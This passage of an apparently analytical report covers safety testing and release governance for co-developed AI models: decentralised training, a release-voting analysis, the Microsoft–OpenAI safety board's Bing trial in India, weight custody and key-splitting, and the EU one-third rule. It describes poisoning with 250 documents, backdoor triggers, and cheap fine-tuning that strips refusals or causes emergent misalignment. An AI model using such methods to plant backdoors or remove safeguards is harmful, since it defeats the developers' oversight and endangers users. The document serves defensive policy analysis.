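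Prime Intellect built its later model, the 106-billion-parameter INTELLECT-3, without decentralised training. The company took a base model from the Chinese developer Z.ai and post-trained it on a single cluster of 512 chips. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) gives results in its evaluation section for six benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and general reasoning. For testing purposes, this is the familiar arrangement in which one developer pre-trains a model and another post-trains it.

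Nous Research did report a test of refusals for Hermes 4.3, a 36-billion-parameter model that it built on one from ByteDance and post-trained entirely on Psyche with 24 nodes. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* announces a leading score on RefusalBench and treats it as evidence that the model is helpful and aligned with its user's values. A safety tester would want to know which harmful requests the model answered, and anyone can check because Nous has published the full set of answers.

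The publishers may have run other tests without reporting them. These models were also well behind the most capable ones. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that users would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. The model was therefore unlikely to have a dangerous ability that other public models lacked. But a short dangerous-capability test would have cost little compared with the training and provided some evidence.

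Every Covenant-72B contributor needed a complete copy of the model to train it, so any of them could have tested a checkpoint during training, or leaked one.

### When nobody holds all the weights

Pluralis divides the model itself. For Pluralis-8B, it split the network into seven consecutive slices, and each contributor's machine held one. A coordinating machine called a trainer sent text to a machine with the first slice, passed the result to one with the second, and so on to the seventh, which computed the network's error. The trainer then went through the slices in reverse so that each machine could adjust its weights. Trainers hold no weights, and the machines that do have access only to their own slice.

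Avraham and colleagues say that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". But in this run, Pluralis operated the first and last slices itself, and its machines saved checkpoints of the slices in cloud storage, so it could presumably have joined those files and tested the whole model. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run wasn't truly decentralised and describe training without a central organiser as a goal. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a way for a group to train and run a model without ever assembling its weights.

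If the design works as intended, testers have to send their questions through the network. They can still run ordinary capability tests and red-teaming. To train away the model's refusals, however, they would need people holding every slice to cooperate and to work on a separate copy to avoid damaging the original.

Freezing the release candidate is also more complicated. Every machine has to stop training, and each slice needs its own checksum. Several machines hold slightly different copies of the same slice. In Pluralis-8B, the copies averaged only 5% of their weights every 20 training steps, so averaging all the weights took 400 steps. Identical prompts routed through different machines could therefore run on slightly different models. The network should synchronize all copies of each slice before testing begins.

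Confidential testing is also difficult, because whoever runs the first slice of the model can read the questions and whoever runs the last can read the answers. An evaluator could not safely send a detailed weapons question through a stranger's computer, so the first and last slices should run on machines the evaluator trusts, as they could have in Pluralis-8B.

In return, the design makes a release easier to reverse. If everyone who holds the fourth slice switches it off, nobody can use the model. That protection fails if seven people with different slices pool them or one person joins seven times under different names, unless the network has another defence against copying.

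### How one contributor can spoil the model

A contributor can poison a model by slipping harmful examples into its training data. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how much poisoned text such an attack needs. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

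At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to the trigger, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In separate fine-tuning experiments, the team created backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

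A small partner can therefore do as much damage as a large one. Reading a sample of a partner's data won't help much. South's five trillion tokens would fill about three billion documents of the length used in the study, so an evaluator who read a random million of them would have about an 8% chance of seeing any of 250 poisoned documents. Ordinary tests can also miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

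Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened backdoors, by amounts that varied with how they had poisoned the model. West's post-training might therefore weaken a backdoor planted through South's data, but the partners couldn't count on it, and nobody would do any clean training after West. The experiments don't establish that 250 documents would be enough to make the shared model dangerous, because they stopped at 13 billion parameters, the shared model is much larger, and producing gibberish is much simpler than helping with a weapon.

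Someone who contributes only computing power can still send a harmful update. Macrocosmos opened a training run to anyone in June 2025, and it collapsed almost immediately, which Cruz attributes to overload and deliberate attacks. Covenant-72B was better defended, with software that measured whether each update reduced the model's errors on small samples of text, checked for copied work and scaled down unusually large changes. In an average round, 24.4 contributors submitted updates and the software accepted 16.9. These checks should catch idle contributors and crude sabotage, but they would be unlikely to reject an update that improved the model's predictions on ordinary text while also planting a backdoor.

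#### Merging a safe model with an unsafe one

Partners can also train complete models separately and then average their weights, which is the simplest form of model merging. It works best when the models started from the same checkpoint. Developers usually choose the mixture for its skills, so they can lose safety training without intending to. Suppose West's model answers 2% of dangerous requests, while South's has excellent biology skills but answers 60%. The partners try several mixtures and keep the one with the best biology score. That mixture answers 35% of dangerous requests, so most of West's safety training has been lost.

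The merged model's behaviour isn't necessarily halfway between that of its parent models, so nobody can calculate it from their separate test results. The partners should measure how often each candidate mixture gives dangerous answers, and set a limit on that rate before they compare skills. They could also repeat the safety training after merging. A modular model carries a similar risk, because the router may send a dangerous request to the one module whose owner never trained it to refuse.

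### What can replace inspection

#### Contributor attestations

An attestation is a signed statement about a contribution, such as the one North should ask South to make about laboratory protocols in its dataset. If the statement is false, the other partners have grounds for a claim, but it can't reveal problems South doesn't know about. If an attacker planted documents on websites that South later copied, South could honestly sign that it knew of no poisoned data.

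South can make its statement easier to check by publishing a checksum of the dataset before training. In a later dispute, an auditor can confirm that South has produced the same files, though not that it trained on them. Software checks can provide some of the missing evidence. Pluralis's admission service, for example, verified the program that contributors were running. But a contributor running the right program can still feed it bad data if the project lets contributors choose their own. Psyche's design allows this, since participants can keep data private on their own servers, according to Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*.

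An attestation is also worth little if nobody can find the person who signed it. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Prime Intellect's report on a decentralised reinforcement learning run, thanks 18 contributors of computing power, mostly by online handle. Lidin and colleagues could count Covenant-72B's contributors only by their blockchain identifiers, which can change owners. Open projects may have to accept computing power from anonymous contributors, but they can still require data suppliers to identify themselves.

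#### Secure computation

Cryptographic methods let partners compute a result together without showing one another their inputs. If West and South used one to search for leaked test questions, instead of exchanging hashes, West would no longer depend on South to report the matches honestly. The count would be correct for the files South entered, but South could still leave some out, so the method works best with the published checksum.

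Some privacy methods make testing harder. In federated training with secure aggregation, the coordinator sees only the sum of the data owners' updates. This protects their data, but the coordinator cannot tell which owner sent a strange update. Partners who worry more about sabotage than about leaks may prefer to let a trusted evaluator see the individual updates.

Differential privacy adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. Including or excluding a record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. For *k* records, the limit is e^(*k*ε). With ε = 0.01, one document can raise a probability by only about 1%, but 250 documents can multiply it by up to about 12. By itself, differential privacy therefore gives only a weak guarantee against a poisoner with a few hundred documents.

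#### Testing the modules and the assembled model

Testing each module can show which owner's data introduced a dangerous skill, but it can't replace testing the assembled model. With a modular design such as FlexOlmo, testers who get an alarming answer from the complete model can remove one module at a time and repeat the question. After federated training, the same experiment would require new training runs.

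None of this rules out a backdoor, since testers would have to guess the trigger. They can search for triggers with automated attacks, and finding one proves that the model has a problem, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor.

When strangers supply the computing power, the organiser can also train a second model itself for comparison. Nous Research did this for Hermes 4.3 to check the quality of the training. It trained one version on Psyche and another conventionally, and the Psyche version scored higher on a set of tasks. A large difference in refusals between two such models would be reason to suspect tampering. The comparison doubles the training work, and it can't reveal poisoned data that went into both versions.

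#### A publisher who answers for the model

These methods all leave some doubt, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and answer for that decision. A named publisher can require attestations, reject a module, pay for tests and delay the release. It also has a reason to ask whether the data are clean, though it can't know for certain. If the model is modular, the publisher should list the versions it has tested, so that users know when they have assembled an untested one.

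A single company can answer for safety tests even when training is decentralised. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says that programs on a blockchain coordinate the training runs "with no human intermediary", but Nous chose the base model for Hermes 4.3, ran the evaluations and released the result under its own name. When no one assembles the weights, responsibility naturally falls to whoever gives the public access to the network. Several companies might do that at once, so the contributors should name one of them as responsible before training starts.

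The partners should also name a successor in case the team responsible for the model leaves. BlockEden.xyz reports that the team behind Covenant-72B left its network about six weeks after the model appeared. The weights remain under an open licence. If a user discovers a backdoor in them next year, the remaining contributors will need to know who should investigate it and warn everyone who has a copy.

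## Deciding on release when partners disagree

Once the testers report their results, North, South and West have a week to decide whether to release the model. North may find the results good enough while South wants another month of biology tests, and a pass mark won't resolve the disagreement if the score is close to it. The partners need a rule for deciding and some assurance that everyone will follow it. The best-documented attempt to provide both is a joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI.

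### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and Microsoft built them into products such as its search engine, Bing. In 2021 the two companies set up the Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. According to Microsoft's statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit (Microsoft, 2023), the companies had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment", such as its use in a product. Each review included finding out what the model could do, and staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, with adversarial tests and outside evaluations where appropriate.

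Microsoft then conducted its own review, testing the model inside the finished product, where filters and other safeguards could affect the results.

The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft and OpenAI first red-teamed GPT-4 together for use in Bing's chatbot. A team of experts then red-teamed the chatbot itself over many rounds before a limited preview.

Microsoft's description of the board doesn't give the thresholds, the members or the voting rule. The voting rule matters because neither company can form a majority alone. Unless someone had a tie-breaking vote, the rule must have either let one company block a release or let a release go ahead unless both objected.

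#### The trial in India

In 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft tested an early version on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024 (reposted in The Lowdown, 2024). He had heard from others that the board had not approved it. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling the model out more widely.

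Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first replied that the trial had used no OpenAI models. After the article appeared, he said that Bing had run "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. (A flight is a limited test on real users.) He confirmed that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand and said that it approved the trial later. Shaw did not explain in his statement why nobody asked the board, or what the board did when it found out.

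The New Yorker returned to the trial in April 2026, in an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), they found that OpenAI had advised against the trial and Microsoft went ahead anyway. The summary also says that OpenAI's leaders didn't know of the trial at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the advice unless it came from staff below them. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, described the incident as "kind of completely ignored". The summary places Microsoft's confirmation after the investigation, but Shaw had given it almost two years earlier.

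Chief executive Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman did not mention the trial in a six-hour meeting of OpenAI's own board, which was separate from the joint board, according to TBPN Digest (2025). Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, later heard about it informally and by chance.

The board was supposed to review models before any downstream deployment, at least as Microsoft described the rules in 2023. Showing a model's answers to Bing's users looks like such a deployment, though one could argue that a small experiment isn't a release. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified about the experiment in May 2026 as a witness called by Elon Musk's lawyers in his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that she said the model hadn't posed a huge risk but that the company needed "to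 set strong precedents" for more powerful ones. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI.

#### The Bing launch

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. This time there had been a review, and Shaw said that a "predecessor" of the safety board had approved the release. That is odd because Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021. Perhaps the companies had reorganised the board in between. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. Microsoft responded in part by limiting the number of exchanges in a session, because the chatbot's behaviour tended to drift in long conversations.

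The Wall Street Journal reported later in 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching so soon. If that is right, people at OpenAI had serious doubts about a product that the joint reviewers had approved. Either OpenAI's representatives voted for release despite their colleagues' advice, or nobody told the reviewers about the doubts before they voted.

#### Which features the board had approved

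In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The story comes from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises. According to TBPN Digest, Toner found out by asking for the documentation.

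OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified under oath for the Musk trial that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the deployment safety board, TechYes (2026) reports. Murati sent the model to the safety board anyway, according to AI Directory. But Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, Piedmont Exedra reports. If Murati and the lawyer were talking about the same model, at least one account is wrong or incomplete.

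OpenAI told the New York Times in 2024 that it was proud of its record of providing safe systems. Two of its new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, also answered Toner and McCauley in print that year. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reports that they cited a law firm's review, which rejected the idea that any safety concern had required replacing Altman. Their reply addressed Altman's removal and left open how many features the joint board had approved.

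If the board had kept a shared register of approvals, listing the model's checksum, the feature, the date and any conditions for each, Toner could have looked it up. Co-developers should give every partner's directors direct access to such a register, because executives who want to launch can't be relied on to report a refusal. The directors should also try the model. *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an essay by Nathan Labenz, one of GPT-4's red-teamers, recounts that OpenAI's board hadn't tried GPT-4 before its early release and didn't know of the ways around its safeguards.

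#### After the partnership changed

Microsoft and OpenAI have since revised their partnership twice. A restructuring of OpenAI in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27% of the for-profit company, according to People Matters. In April 2026 the two companies announced an amended agreement to simplify the relationship. Spoiled Lunch's *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026) summarises the agreement. Neither company seems to have said whether the joint board still exists.

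Each company now publishes its own safety process. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft tests its most advanced models for early signs of dangerous abilities during and after training and again before deployment. It promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. Microsoft also runs the same early tests when it fine-tunes another developer's model with more than a third of the compute used to train the original. OpenAI (2026) published its own governance framework in May.

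The non-profit OpenAI Foundation says that OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation and oversees safety across the whole organisation. Fortune (2025) reports that in 2025 OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware to put safety decisions before financial ones. Not For Private Gain (2026), which has campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" can halt the release of a model. Even if it can, the committee has no obvious power over a model already on Microsoft's own servers, which was the problem in India.

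### How many objections should stop a release

North, South and West could let any one partner block the release, decide by majority, or release the model unless all three object. Suppose each partner spots a real danger with probability 0.7 and raises a false alarm about a safe model with probability 0.1, independently of the others.

If three partners test a model independently, each with a 30% chance of missing a danger and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm on a safe model, the release rule affects how often they make each error. When any one partner can block release, a dangerous model is released only if all three miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. Under the same rule, a safe model is released only if nobody raises a false alarm, which has a probability of 0.9³, or 72.9%. Under majority rule, the partners block a dangerous model if at least two of them spot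 the danger, which has a probability of 78.4% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% for exactly two, plus 0.7³ = 34.3% for all three).

We can compare the financial costs of the rules using the earlier example, in which the model has a 4% chance of causing a €300 million accident. We also assume that blocking a safe model costs the partners €10 million in lost sales and repeated tests.

| Rule | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked | Expected cost (€ million) |
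|---|---|---|---|
| Any one partner can block | 97.3% | 27.1% | 2.93 |
| A majority can block | 78.4% | 2.8% | 2.86 |
| All three must object | 34.3% | 0.1% | 7.89 |

The single veto and the majority vote cost almost the same. The single veto is cheaper if a needless block costs less than about €9.7 million, and the majority vote is cheaper above that. Requiring all three partners to object would be cheaper than a majority vote only if a needless block cost more than about €204 million, two thirds of the cost of the accident. If the accident were ten times as expensive, the threshold between the single veto and the majority vote would rise to €97 million.

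The partners can use different rules for different kinds of release. A majority vote may be enough for releasing a model only through their own servers, but a single partner should be able to block the publication of weights, because the partners cannot withdraw them once published.

But letting any one partner veto a release would block about 30% of all models, and about seven in eight of those would be safe. If one partner objects and the other two find nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous is only 3.1%, lower than the 4% before anyone tested it. After a few such vetoes, North and West might stop taking South's objections seriously. They would more readily accept a veto that delayed release by two weeks for a repeat test than one that ended the project.

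The partners also differ in skill, and a vote can overrule the partner with the best judgement. Suppose West's red-teamers would spot 90% of dangers and the other two partners 50% each. A majority vote would catch only 70%, because North and South would sometimes outvote West when it was right. West should be able to stop a release by itself over a cyberattack test, and perhaps South's virologists should have the same power over biology tests.

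### Why the partners tend to be wrong together

Those figures hold only if the partners' errors are independent, which is rarely true of co-developers. Suppose all three partners use the same benchmark, and it has no questions about one danger in five. Each partner independently spots 87.5% of the dangers the benchmark covers and none of the others, so each still spots 70% overall. With a single veto, the partners now catch 79.8% of dangers instead of 97.3%. Adding more partners who use the same benchmark could never raise the figure above 80%, because it doesn't cover the remaining fifth.

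False alarms can coincide too. If every false alarm comes from a faulty question in the shared benchmark, all three partners object to the same safe models, and a majority vote blocks 10% of safe models instead of 2.8%. The partners can reduce both problems by varying their methods, as they would when paying for repeated tests.

Shared incentives have a similar effect. All the partners have spent money on the model and earn more if it launches on time, so a partner that notices a danger may keep quiet. If each speaks up about only half of the dangers it notices, the single veto catches 72.5% of dangers and a majority vote only 28.2%. Both figures assume that each partner decides independently whether to speak up. If pressure over the launch date keeps them all quiet in the same half of cases, the single veto catches 48.7%.

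Microsoft and OpenAI both had a strong interest in launching. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI's safety protocols, including the joint board, "rarely seemed to slow anything down". This may be because the companies' shared incentives discouraged objections, but it could also be because the models the board reviewed were acceptable.

A partner that sells a rival product might block the shared model to protect its own sales, or offer to withdraw its veto for a larger share of the revenue. The partners can make this harder by requiring anyone who objects to cite a test result and say what new evidence would resolve the objection.

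The partners can also record their votes before discussing them. If North speaks first and is enthusiastic, South may decide that its own doubts aren't worth raising, and the three votes then contain little more information than North's alone. Each partner should send its written judgement to the outside evaluator, who reveals all three together.

### When every partner holds the weights

Because North, South and West all hold the finished weights, a veto stops a release only if the others respect it. In the worst case, every partner that sees no danger releases the model despite the objections. The model then stays private only if all three spot the danger, which happens 34.3% of the time. So although the agreement may give each partner a veto, in practice the partners have the weakest rule in the table. If ten partners held the weights, all ten would spot the danger only 2.8% of the time.

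*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. The unilateralist's curse arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts if it seems beneficial on balance. Because their estimates of the benefits contain errors, the person who acts is likely to be the one who has overestimated them most. The winner of an auction tends to overpay for the same reason. In one of the paper's examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne strain of HIV. Most think it too dangerous to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

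A partner with good intentions can still wrongly favour release. Suppose releasing the shared model would do €10 million more harm than good, and each partner's estimate of the release's net value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of €10 million. A single partner would wrongly think the release worthwhile about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one partner would think so is about 40% with three partners and 82% with ten.

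Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They can talk to the others and follow a joint decision or, if that isn't possible, at least treat the others' reluctance as evidence. Suppose West finds nothing wrong with the model but North and South both object. From its own test alone, West would put the chance of danger at 1.4%. Counting the two objections as well, with the same detection and false-alarm rates as before, raises the chance to about 40%.

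The jump to 40% assumes that North and South reached their conclusions independently, and they may have used the same faulty test. A group can also be too cautious as a whole, in which case a lone partner that releases a useful model benefits everyone. But co-developers have commercial reasons to think their model safe, so too much caution is probably less common than too little.

The trial in India involved only two companies, but the structure was similar. Microsoft had a working copy of an early GPT-4 and a search engine with users to try it on. It could begin the trial without the joint board's help, so the board's authority depended on Microsoft choosing to ask for its approval.

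### Making a refusal hold

#### One custodian for the weights

If only North holds the weights, South and West can't release the model on their own. North misses a danger 30% of the time, so a danger gets through 30% of the time, compared with 65.7% in the worst case with three holders. But North can still release the model without asking anyone. A custodian with no stake in the launch, such as a supercomputing centre, would be better, and could promise to release the weights only after a vote under the agreed rule.

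The custodian must also hold the earlier checkpoints. South's checkpoint has already received 82% of the computation used to train the finished model, so South could keep it, do its own post-training and release the result. The simplest solution is for all three partners to train on the custodian's machines and never take copies off them. South could still load its private dataset there in encrypted form, though it would have to trust the custodian not to read the data during training.

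When one custodian holds the model weights, every partner depends on that custodian's security and prices. Independent testing also becomes harder because each partner has to ask for access. The custodian should therefore be required to give every partner a fixed amount of testing time, including time for tests that need changes to a copy of the weights.

Microsoft's framework has a comparable rule for internal use. Only core research and the safety and security teams can access the weights of its most capable models, and Microsoft encrypts the weights of high-risk models. Co-developers would need to agree on who counts as a core researcher at each partner, or too many engineers could gain access.

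#### Release keys

The partners can also encrypt the finished weights and divide the key, so that no partner can unlock them alone. A standard method called secret sharing uses simple geometry. Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*. North receives the value at *x* = 1, which is 11, South receives 15 and West receives 19. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key where *x* = 0. One partner alone can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share gives no clue at all.)

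If the computer uses a straight line to split the key, any two of the three partners can open the weights, so a majority can decide. If it uses a quadratic curve instead, all three have to take part, so each partner has a veto. But losing a single share would then lock everyone out for good, so the partners would need to leave a backup share with someone outside the project.

In October 2015, around the time OpenAI was founded, Altman emailed Musk proposing a safety board, which he called the "second key" for releases, according to TechYes (2026). The email later became an exhibit in the trial. In India, however, Microsoft could run the model without the joint board's approval.

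Encryption protects weights only in storage. A computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them. West will also have had the unencrypted weights throughout post-training. The keys therefore work best with a custodian who runs the training and tests and encrypts the release candidate when the partners freeze it.

#### Escalation to an outsider

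Alternatively, any partner could pause the release for a short time, and an outsider would decide whether to extend the pause. If the outsider blocks 90% of the dangerous models it reviews and 5% of the safe ones, this process would stop 87.6% of all dangerous models and 1.4% of all safe ones, both better than under a majority vote. The outsider would review about 30% of models. At €1 million per review, the expected cost is about €1.9 million, compared with €2.86 million for a majority vote.

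The advantage of using an outsider depends on its skill. If the outsider were no better than the partners, spotting 70% of dangerous models and wrongly blocking 10% of safe ones, the process would stop 68.1% of dangerous models, compared with 78.4% under a majority vote. To match the vote, the outsider has to spot at least 81% of the dangerous models that reach it. A retired judge could settle a dispute about what the agreement means but would struggle to interpret a virology test score. It also helps if the outsider hasn't already tested the model, since an evaluator asked to review its own work has a reason to confirm it.

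The outside reviewer should see the full logs as well as each side's summary, and should have a deadline of perhaps ten working days. The model should stay private until the review is finished, even if the deadline passes. Otherwise, a partner that wants to launch could get its way by answering the reviewer's questions slowly.

#### Whistleblower channels

A partner may find a way around custody and keys, so the others need to hear quickly if one does. The public learned of the India trial about two years late, from Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. He had refused to sign the company's standard non-disparagement agreement when he left, although he believed that refusing put about $1.7 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI has said it never took back anyone's vested equity and would release former employees from such agreements.

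Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter in 2024 calling for a way to raise safety concerns anonymously. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". OpenAI replied that it already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. Microsoft has since updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*.

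An internal hotline is of limited use in a shared project. If an engineer at West reports that the company is preparing an early trial on customers, the report would go to the managers who approved the trial. Legal protection may not help either. The lawyer Lawrence Lessig, who advised the group behind the letter, pointed out that whistleblower laws have typically covered reports of illegal activity, and skipping a voluntary review usually isn't illegal. The engineer would therefore depend on the agreement's confidentiality exception for safety reports. The partners could also name one contact outside all three companies to whom any employee can report anonymously. The contact would check the register of approvals and, if it had no entry for West's trial, alert North and South the same day.

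## Testing the versions each partner makes from a shared base

After the shared model's release, North, South and West can each make a derived version by training their copy of the weights further. West might make one for insurance claims and South one for its laboratories. The September test results don't cover these versions.

### How further training weakens safeguards

During post-training, a model learns to refuse dangerous requests. These refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model does, so later training can change them. If West trains its copy on insurance documents, the training rewards the model for handling those documents well and does nothing to preserve its refusals.

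Two studies in 2023 showed that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20 (*Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). The model then gave fully harmful answers to 88.8% of harmful test requests, up from 1.8%. Gade and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for under $200.

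Those attacks were deliberate, but Qi and colleagues also trained the smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. This result is more worrying for co-developers because West could cause the same damage without meaning to. In later work, Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, which may be why a little more training can undo it.

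Newer models have the same weakness. In *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft trained 15 open models on a single prompt, which asked for a fake news article that could cause panic. This weakened the models' refusals on many other subjects. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 13% to 93%.

Training can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the new data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. About 20% of the time, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions that had nothing to do with code. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates of up to 50% for some models. A partner that tested only the code its coding assistant writes would miss such answers.

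A derived version may also be more capable than its base. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) studied techniques such as fine-tuning and giving a model tools. Most of these improved benchmark scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training did.

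Some safeguards survive further training better than others. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the pre-training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens of such text, though they could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. So if South removes laboratory protocols from its dataset before training, every later version gets some protection, but refusals that West adds afterwards may not survive the next round of training.

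Further training can also repair safeguards. The data company Scale AI post-trained NVIDIA's Nemotron models to resist misuse in four areas of risk. According to Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), each round took little computing power and the models kept their general abilities. Scale AI sells this service and wrote some of the tests, so an independent replication would be useful.

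### The one-third rule

The EU's AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

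The shared model took 1.1×10^25 FLOP, and a third of that is about 3.7×10^24. Suppose West continues training by itself, for its own product. It becomes a provider under this rule if it uses 4×10^24 FLOP (36% of the original compute), but not if it uses 3×10^24 (27%). In the first case, the Commission presumes that West's version belongs to the systemic-risk class because the shared model does. West must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties, including safety evaluations, but it may limit its technical documentation to what it changed.

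If a modifier can't know or estimate the original compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3×10^24) for a base with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3×10^22) for other bases. A modifier without that information who used 3.5×10^24 FLOP on a base with systemic risk might therefore become a provider when West, which knows the real total, would not.

The European Commission reasons that a large modification needs a lot of data and changes the risk in ways the original provider couldn't foresee. It expects few modifiers to qualify as providers at present. Its *General FAQ* presents this as a benefit, because most developers can build on existing models without a provider's obligations.

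Compute is a poor guide to changes in safeguards, though. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on ten 500-token examples, repeated five times (25,000 tokens in total), takes about 1.5×10^16 FLOP, roughly 240 million times less than the threshold. Such training arguably changes the model's systemic risk significantly and makes the modifier a provider anyway, since the one-third figure is only indicative. But a partner that wants to avoid testing will cite that figure.

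Repeated changes are another difficulty. West might make three updates of 1.5×10^24 FLOP each, for a total of 4.5×10^24. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify whether to add such updates together, and advises modifiers to keep a running total.

A similar question arises when one partner modifies another's version. Suppose West adds 3×10^24 FLOP to the shared model and South then adds 4×10^24 to West's version. South has used more than a third of the shared model's compute, but less than a third of the 1.4×10^25 FLOP used in total to train West's version. The guidelines don't specify which of these two models would be "the original model".

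### Whether a partner counts as a downstream actor

The one-third rule applies to a downstream actor that is "distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf". Further training by or for the provider counts as work on the same model, even after release. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), this means that the original provider never creates a new model by further training its own, however much compute it uses.

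A consortium member's position therefore depends on who the original provider is and for whom the member is working. If North is the provider, the likely results are:

| Who trains further | Starting point | Compute (FLOP) | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, for itself | Released model | Any amount | Same model; North's duties continue |
| West, on North's behalf | Released model | Any amount | Same model; North's duties continue |
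| West, for itself | Released model | 3×10^24 | West is not a new provider |
| West, for itself | Released model | 4×10^24 | West is a new provider |
| West, for itself | South's unreleased checkpoint | 2×10^24 | West is the provider of a model with 1.1×10^25 FLOP, if it releases it under its own name |

In the last row, West meets the ordinary definition of a provider if it releases under its own name the model it builds from South's checkpoint. West uses far less than a third of the checkpoint's 9×10^24 FLOP, but that threshold is for downstream modifiers. The law firm CMS describes these as actors who adapt a model "already placed on the market" (CMS's *General-purpose AI models*), and nobody has placed South's checkpoint on the market. West must also count the compute behind the weights it started from, which takes the total over 10^25 FLOP.

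West is harder to classify if the consortium itself is the provider. If the partners founded a joint company, West is a separate legal person from that company, so the one-third rule can apply to it. If the consortium has no legal personality, one could argue that West is part of the original provider. Every version West trained would then count as the same model, and the group would have to keep assessing products that only West controls. A more workable reading is that West acts for the consortium only when it follows the joint plan. The Commission has left the question to case-by-case assessment.

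Who counts as the modifier may also depend on who controls the weights. The Commission's footnote on this gives fine-tuning through a programming interface as an example. West holds its own copy, which suggests that West is the modifier. If West instead fine-tuned a copy on North's servers, North might be responsible for the result.

#### Small changes

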